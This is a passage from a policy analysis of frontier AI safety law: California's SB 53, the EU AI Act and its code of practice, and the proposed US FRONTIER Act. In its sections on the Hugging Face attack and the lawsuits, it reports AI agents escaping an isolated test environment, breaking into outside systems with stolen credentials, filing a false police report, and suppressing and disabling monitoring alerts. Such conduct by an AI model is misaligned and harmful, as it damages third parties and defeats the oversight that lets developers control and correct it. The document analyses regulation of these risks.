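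In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that developers needed safety protocols. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how the technology was developing. SB 53 only partly addresses these objections, because it keeps the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue test that narrows the group of companies with the heaviest duties.

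After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose an alternative. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommends a "trust but verify" approach. The state would let developers design their own safety practices but require them to disclose enough for others to check them. The committee's analysis quotes the report's comparison with the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

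Several clauses of SB 53 come from this advice. The experts recommended that developers be required to report incidents and that users be able to do so voluntarily, and the act lets members of the public report incidents too. They wanted policymakers to focus on risks that older technologies, such as search engines, do not already pose, which helps to explain why the act excludes information that is already public. They also warned that any threshold would go out of date, so under the act the Department of Technology makes recommendations each year.

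The final version of California's SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. An earlier version required an annual independent audit of whether each developer followed its own plan. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an analysis of that version, the audits would have begun in 2030 to give a new auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped them in response to opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm. They made risk assessments for internal models confidential, whereas earlier drafts would have made them public.

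Earlier drafts also let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Now only the legislature can update it. Anthropic supported the bill, while two technology industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it. Other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

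### New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois' SB 315 includes the annual audit that California removed.

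The Illinois audit may reveal failures that also matter to officials in other states, such as California, because a developer that sells the same model across the country is unlikely to keep a separate plan for each state. The benefit will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, for the reasons Coglianese and Crum give. Congress could also preempt all three laws.

### Can anyone verify compliance?

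Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. A state that regulates too early may lock in rules that do not work, but one that waits for proof may act too late. By making companies disclose what they know, California can gather evidence for better laws later. Singer and colleagues say the act also empowers government bodies to check companies' claims.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) disputes that last point. The campaign group argues that the act provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and makes enforcement depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

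The text of the act favors the campaign group's argument. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries, but developers write both. Employees can send tips to the attorney general. The act doesn't let officials inspect a company, run a test or demand the unredacted plan that the developer has to keep. Officials can use investigative powers from other laws, but they first need a reason to investigate, whereas an inspector who visits every year does not.

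Singer and colleagues accept that the law needs to be strengthened. They write that California will have to find more qualified evaluators, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that could automate AI research. They also identify early choices that will shape the law for years, including which companies it should cover, how detailed the plans must be, and how officials should sort information about incidents.

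Their report is a guide to making the law work, and several of its contributors have ties to the law. Cuéllar, who co-led the expert group behind the law, has since joined Anthropic. Another author now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI. These ties give the contributors practical knowledge but make the report a weaker source on whether the law's approach was right.

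### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during the law's first year, OpenAI had the kind of incident the law's drafters had worried about. AI agents running on two models it was testing, one of them unreleased, escaped an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention when models misbehave, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

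It is unclear whether the attack was a critical safety incident under SB 53. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control do not seem to apply, because the attack is not known to have killed or injured anyone. There are also no reports of damage on the scale of a catastrophe. The remaining category is deception, which requires that the agents deceived OpenAI in order to defeat its controls, that the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and that the test was not designed to provoke deception. A company could dispute each of these points.

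The act's planning duties fit the case better. OpenAI's plan must describe how the company manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If OpenAI broke a specific promise in the plan to isolate or monitor such models, the attorney general could seek a penalty even though nobody was hurt. If the plan was vague, the attorney general might have nothing to enforce.

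### The attorney general's suit

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta's office had begun investigating the company after the attack. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

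According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers, and that it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. He also alleges that agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases with health information, and gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

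He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyber attacks. Many may have been minor. But under SB 53's definitions, developers do not have to report a loss of control that injures nobody and involves no deception, so the state could not rely on incident reports to reveal such a pattern.

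Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that it responded to his subpoenas with mostly public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behaviour (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He told the Associated Press that this included publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards, and creating a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to, but objected that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.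 No court has ruled on the allegations.

### Why older laws carry the case

The complaint's title page cites two older laws but not SB 53. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The other is public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. Under this law, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

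SB 53 may still be relevant to the case despite Bonta's choice of laws. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so a breach of another statute might support a claim under it, and SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which resembles the conduct SB 53 prohibits. Even so, he did not need a frontier AI law to bring the case.

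The older laws also allow more of the remedies the state wants. Bonta is asking for court orders that would change how OpenAI works, and for the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53's enforcement clause allows neither. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek such court orders directly. The requested fines are small. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. The court could count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as one.

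The older laws don't set a clear standard in advance. Under SB 53, the attorney general can compare a company's conduct with a published document. To prove a nuisance, he has to persuade a court that the testing was unreasonably dangerous, and OpenAI can reply that nobody had defined safe testing when it did the work. The suit also came four months after the attack, while a plan that made OpenAI check its test environment more carefully could have helped beforehand.

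The Associated Press reports that Bonta's case also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, citing the company's October announcement that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Disclosure gives the state evidence that it might otherwise struggle to obtain, even when it sues under a different law. Using disclosures this way also gives companies a reason to publish no more than the law requires.

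### A suit by civil society groups

The same month, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. The title page of Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which sets out their case, cites only that law. The four organisations could not have sought penalties under SB 53, because only the attorney general can do that.

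The groups allege that the companies' agents have already broken the law without human direction. Their examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to Philadelphia's police, and access to Georgia's paywalled vote count data. News reports they cite attribute the last two to Anthropic's models. The groups also quote the companies' leaders on the technology's dangers, including Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". Such an estimate shows that a company takes the risk seriously, but not that its conduct is unlawful.

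Most of the case concerns whether the companies' precautions are good enough. The groups allege that the developers have "no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm and no reliable way to control their systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each cite its published safety plan in reply. But a weak plan can still satisfy SB 53, and the groups want a judge to stop conduct that such a plan might permit.

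## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives developers of highly capable models legal duties about severe risks, whether or not they have written a safety plan. The Act calls these models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk." A separate code of practice describes in detail how to meet the duties and requires a safety plan. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still obey the Act.

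### Binding duties and a voluntary code

Article 55 of the Act contains the main duties. Developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyber attacks, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Article 55 doesn't specify how developers must do this, because legislators considered the technology too new and left the detail to a more flexible code.

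The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to draft the code and published it in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers severe risks. Two other chapters cover transparency and copyright.

Article 55 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can add smaller models that pose a similar risk. It has no revenue test, so a start-up with $400 million in revenue would be exempt from California's planning duty but not from this one. Using outside estimates, CSIS counted three models above California's threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more above only the EU's. The experts who led the drafting of the code had expected the rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced on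 Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web version of the code, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

A company that drops a promise from a purely voluntary plan has no further obligation to keep it. By contrast, a company that refuses to sign the code is still subject to Article 55 and has to show in some other way that it complies. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show compliance, although the code's opening page states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

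### What the code fixes and what the company decides

The table sorts the main contents of the safety and security chapter. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

| Subject | What the code fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Every signatory must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; large-scale manipulation | Which other risks its model poses, after a structured search |
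| Risk tiers | Tiers must be measurable, rest on capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached | Where each tier lies and how much risk is acceptable |
| Going ahead | The company may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable, with a safety margin | The finding itself and the size of the margin |
| Safeguards | They must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them | Which safeguards to use |
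| Security | A minimum set of attackers to defend against | Whether to aim higher, and substitutes for some listed measures |
| Outside evaluation | Required before release, with two exceptions | Which qualified evaluator to use |
| Model report | Contents, and delivery to the AI Office by the day of release | The argument that the risk is acceptable |
| Incidents | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report | What to do about the incident |
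| Revision | A review at least once a year and a record of every change | What to change |

The code requires a signatory's plan to be "state of the art", which its glossary defines as going beyond the best practice that developers already accept. Few plans would pass if the AI Office took this literally, because SaferAI's researchers found most of them far weaker than a plan combining the companies' best provisions. The code also requires a structured search for risks it does not list, which almost none of those plans included.

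Risk tiers are the code's version of capability thresholds. In the virus example, a company might set one tier for models that can coach a beginner through making a known virus and the next for models that can help an expert design a new one. The company must describe the safeguards each tier would require, explain why they keep the risk acceptable, and estimate when its models will pass the next tier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that companies must set these criteria in advance, so they cannot adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release. But a signatory can revise its tiers if it explains the change and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

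The code's rule on when a company may proceed with a model is firmer than most companies' own promises. A signatory that finds the risks unacceptable must take whatever steps are needed before proceeding, which can include withholding or recalling the model. The rule makes no exception for a company whose rivals proceed anyway, although that was Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing its pledge to pause. Anthropic, which has signed the code, could still argue that a risk is acceptable because rivals' models already pose it, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

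A signatory's security must at least protect its models from insiders and from a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The signatory must also consider any other attackers it expects. The code counts AI models as possible insiders, so a company has to plan for dishonest employees and for a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company's systems.

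In the model report, a company must explain why the risks of releasing the model are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test so that officials can check its interpretation of the results. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report every six months.

### Outside evaluators and incident reports

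The Act allows companies to evaluate their own models, but the code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find a suitable expert. CSIS reports that industry objected that this requirement went beyond the Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not assess their own work. Illinois requires outside review by law, so a company cannot avoid it by declining to sign a code.

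Evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has financial ties to the company and so might not meet this requirement. After release, signatories must also give independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

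The deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. Unlike in California, a company has to report stolen weights even if nobody has been hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face also fits the second category much more easily than any of SB 53's four. Near misses have no separate deadline, but a company may have to revise its model report after one and send the revision to the AI Office. Through these reports, the office might have learned of some of the 80 or more losses of control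 that California's attorney general alleges at OpenAI.

### Who signed

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign, arguing that the rules stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. Its refusal does not exempt its models from Article 55.

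By December 2025, Mistral had still not published the safety plan it pledged in Seoul. If one of its models passes the EU threshold, the code requires the company to write a plan and show the AI Office an unredacted copy. The code requires the company to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### Who judges whether a plan is good enough

A developer could set its first biological threshold high, at a model that can design a new virus without help. A model that helps beginners make a known virus would then trigger no extra safeguards. In California, the developer would meet its planning duty if it published and followed this threshold, and SB 53 does not let any official reject the plan as too weak.

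In Europe, the developer also makes the first judgement, but the AI Office can overrule it. The Office receives the full plan and the model report, and it can ask for the evidence behind the threshold. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has also been able to obtain access to a model for testing, order the company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office enforces the Act and not just the company's plan, so a developer that fully follows an inadequate plan can still be in breach of the Act.

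A company can release its model on the day it delivers the report, without waiting for the Office's approval. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can be up to 15 business days late, as long as the company first sends a shorter one with its reasons for going ahead. The Office may therefore find a weak threshold only after people have started using the model.

The standard is also vague because much depends on whether a risk is "acceptable" or a safeguard "appropriate", and Coglianese and Lazer thought such wording hard to enforce. The AI Office will need experts who can argue with a developer about its own technology. The experts who drafted the code wanted about 200 people to implement the Act, including 100 in the Office's safety unit. In October 2026 the whole Office had around 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will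 protect Europeans. Will they?* The article also reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export controls, so a legal right of access may be of little use if another government can block it.

### The first requests for information

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining enforcement powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the other concerned copyright and training data.

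Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* also quotes her as saying the Commission sent guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation. Officials can make a company explain its practices without first proving a violation, so a request does not mean that the company has broken the law. SB 53 gives California's officials no similar routine power.

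In October the Office asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which its models broke into three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Office's ability to ask for more is a practical advantage over a voluntary system, in which the public learns only what a company decides to reveal. Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

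### Does the Act cover models in testing?

The incidents happened during tests, and legislators and Commission officials disagree about whether the Act applied to them. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replies that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a narrower position from another official, who says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. The official says the rules do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this happened with Hugging Face.

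On the official's reading, the Commission could punish a company for a breakout but might struggle to make it fix an insecure test environment beforehand. That would exclude much of what a safety plan is meant to do. The code is broader, requiring signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to consider their own use of the model. But a signatory could argue that a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's reach.

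The Commission may soon have to take a position. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The case could increase tensions with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

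## Federal proposals in the United States

Congress has not passed a law that requires AI developers to write safety plans. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would go further than California's SB 53 by setting minimum requirements for plans, requiring outside audits and letting the government suspend a dangerous model. It would also stop states from adding some duties of their own, and Trahan is now rewriting that part.

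### From a broad draft to a narrower bill

In June, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that covered catastrophic risk, research funding, school curricula and cybersecurity. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan split it up, and the rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act.

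The table compares the two versions. The June column relies on Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

| Subject | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must write a plan | Developers of the most powerful models with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years |
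| Who sets the standard | The developer writes its own plan | The developer writes its own plan, subject to federal minimum requirements; licensed assessors also judge the largest developers' plans |
| Outside audits | Every six months | Every year, plus an assessment at least every six months for the largest developers |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
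| Power to halt a model | None in Broadband Breakfast's account | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend its development, release or internal use |
| Effect on state law | A three-year bar on state laws about how models are built | A bar on new state duties about transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |

The June draft also protected whistleblowers. None of the FRONTIER Act's nine sections does.

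### Which developers the bill covers

Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report incidents and publish a report on each new model. Only "large" developers, those that pass the revenue and spending tests in the table, would need a safety plan. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed assessor.

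A start-up that earned $400 million last year is exempt from California's planning duty, but the FRONTIER Act would cover it if it had spent $1 billion on AI. A company that spends heavily but sells nothing would still be exempt. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, calls this a loophole. He suggests counting a developer as very large if it passes either the revenue or the spending test.

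King also objects that the government could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law. He would let officials move the threshold in both directions and add tests of what a model can do.

### Who decides whether a plan is good enough

The first main dispute is whether the government should set minimum standards or leave the content of plans to developers. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to write, publish and follow its plan, as California does, and it lists similar subjects for the plan to cover. It would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for plans and would then review them every year.

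In the virus example, a developer could still choose its own test and filter, but the Under Secretary might require it to set its first threshold no higher than the point at which a model can coach a beginner. How far such rules could go is uncertain, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". The summary also says that plans must conform to the minimum requirements, but the bill's planning clause does not mention them. Congress could avoid a later court dispute by adding a sentence that requires plans to conform.

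King praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date. That is a good reason for Congress not to specify a filter, but a weaker objection to minimum requirements that an agency can revise every year. Without any minimum, an audit could confirm only that a developer had followed its own plan, even if that plan was weak.

Large developers would have to commission that kind of compliance audit every year. The auditor could examine records, interview staff and inspect systems, and the developer would have to publish a redacted version of the findings. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

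For very large developers, the bill adds an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. The assessor would judge whether the plan and the safeguards are adequate, including for models that only the developer's staff use. It would report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not hold back an unwelcome finding.

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass if the assessor simply compared the two figures. It would pass even if the developer left out a $100 million filter that could halve the risk, saving $5 billion in expected damage. The test also doesn't account for whether the people who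 bear the risk are the ones who benefit. The definition therefore doesn't require every worthwhile safeguard, though the Under Secretary could demand more through the minimum requirements.

An assessor that finds a plan inadequate would recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor would then give its opinion of the response. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond. The bill sets no fine for having an inadequate plan, although it directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Until those rules exist, a developer might be able to acknowledge the criticism and continue without making the corrections, unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

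Developers would choose and pay their own assessors, which raises the problem of lenient auditors that Coglianese and Crum describe. King expects competition to favour competent assessors, because no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or careless. But some developers may want one known to be easy to satisfy. To discourage leniency, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Assessors would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing the licence would have to be the main deterrent.

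### Faster reports of more incidents

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill. The attack probably fits the bill's definition of a critical safety incident better than California's, because the bill covers any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not it injures anyone. Unauthorised access to model weights also counts without an injury. If OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times, as California's attorney general alleges, the bill might have required it to report many of those cases. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that a brief or minor escape does not qualify.

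The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so poor monitoring could still delay a report, as it could under SB 53. Federal officials would keep the reports confidential but could share them with state attorneys general who opt in. Those attorneys general could also sue developers for penalties and ask courts to order compliance. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a 30-day violation could cost a developer up to $30 million.

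The bill's honesty rules are narrower than SB 53's because each applies only to a particular document. The bill prohibits knowingly false or misleading statements in the report on a model. It also penalises false information in a large developer's registration, and material misrepresentations or omissions in the report that a very large developer must file after an assessment. SB 53 applies wherever a developer makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or a large developer makes one about whether it follows its plan.

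### The power to suspend a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could stop training, public release or use inside the company. If the filter in the virus example failed, a narrower order could prohibit access to the model until a working filter was in place.

An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an urgent case, the Secretary could issue the order before taking those steps. A final order would need written findings and would last up to 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to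 justify the order. After the hearing, the developer could challenge the order in federal court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

The bill's "imminent" condition may be looser than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk, as in SB 53, need only be foreseeable and material. A model could arguably meet that definition for as long as it is available, even if nobody expects an attack soon. The Secretary would therefore have considerable discretion over whether to stop a model.

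The bill would also limit the government by making this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. A developer that pauses voluntarily, as Anthropic did in November, can now resume whenever it likes. Under an emergency order, it would have to meet the stated conditions, persuade a court or wait for the order to expire.

### One national law or many state laws

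The second main dispute is over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The libertarian Cato Institute wants Congress to pass a law that overrides state AI laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary on a frontier AI framework from the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only as "a unifying, preemptive statute". Londono believes experience with other digital technologies has already shown that a patchwork of rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

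The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. It covers state AI laws in general, of which the group counted 131 enacted in 2025, so it provides little evidence about the value of displacing a few laws on catastrophic risk.

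The group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, makes a stronger argument about conflicting rules. He cites online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it, Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He also warns about the cost to small businesses. Neither problem is as serious for frontier safety laws, which put their heaviest duties on a few rich companies. A developer facing two reporting deadlines can satisfy both by meeting the shorter one. It would still have to send similar reports to several governments, and a single national system would remove that duplication.

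State officials fear losing the ability to respond when Congress does not. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze. They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One signatory was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans. The bill failed this year after the White House told the state senate it was "categorically opposed". At a December debate, Keith reports, Fiefia said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but states should keep authority over matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety.

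Consumer and safety groups made a similar case. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the June draft would turn the existing "floor" of state protection into a federal "ceiling". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said in the December debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Courts could then resolve direct conflicts between state and federal rules under ordinary legal principles.

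Obernolte and Trahan answered part of this criticism in July with the FRONTIER Act, which would leave states free to regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws, such as the two California is using against OpenAI. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the June draft "net-negative as written" but called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

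The bill's new wording would prohibit "new substantive obligations", which could leave existing state laws in force, but Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause is aimed at statutes such as those in California, New York and Illinois. The summary mentions no expiry date, whereas the June freeze would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it.

Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Trahan released a new summary, which replaces this clause with what she calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override state laws that protect the public less than it does and leave stronger ones in force. This meets Carson's objection, but it gives companies much less of the uniformity that Cato wants. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. California's 15-day reporting deadline is weaker than the July bill's 72 hours, but its rule against misleading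 statements is stronger, so a court would need to know whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole.

### The voluntary alternative

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to outside assessment in a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord creates no legal duty, so a company that breaks its promise faces criticism but no penalty under it.

A legal right of access could let assessors see much more than they can under the agreements OpenAI signed in November, which keep its assessors out of the company's internal messages. The FRONTIER Act would give a licensed assessor timely access to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. A developer could impose security rules, but the assessor would have to report any important limit on its work. Companies can act on the accord now, whereas the bill would give very large developers at least a year to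 comply after the government licenses a suitable assessor.

Some of the ideas for binding rules also come from people whose companies would have to follow them. King traces licensed private assessors to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Amodei proposed principles for legislation when he announced Anthropic's pause. Tech Times lists Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that the June draft would have covered. These companies have useful experience, but they would benefit from rules that they already meet and that replace stricter state laws.

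### After the midterm elections

According to Saxena, Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. In July, the House Science Committee had approved the eleven bills that contained most of the rest of the June draft, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats control of Congress, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Citing Politico, it says Trahan may advance her rewritten bill without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. Besides the new approach to state law, her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. She has not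 released the full text. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it unless it passes before January.

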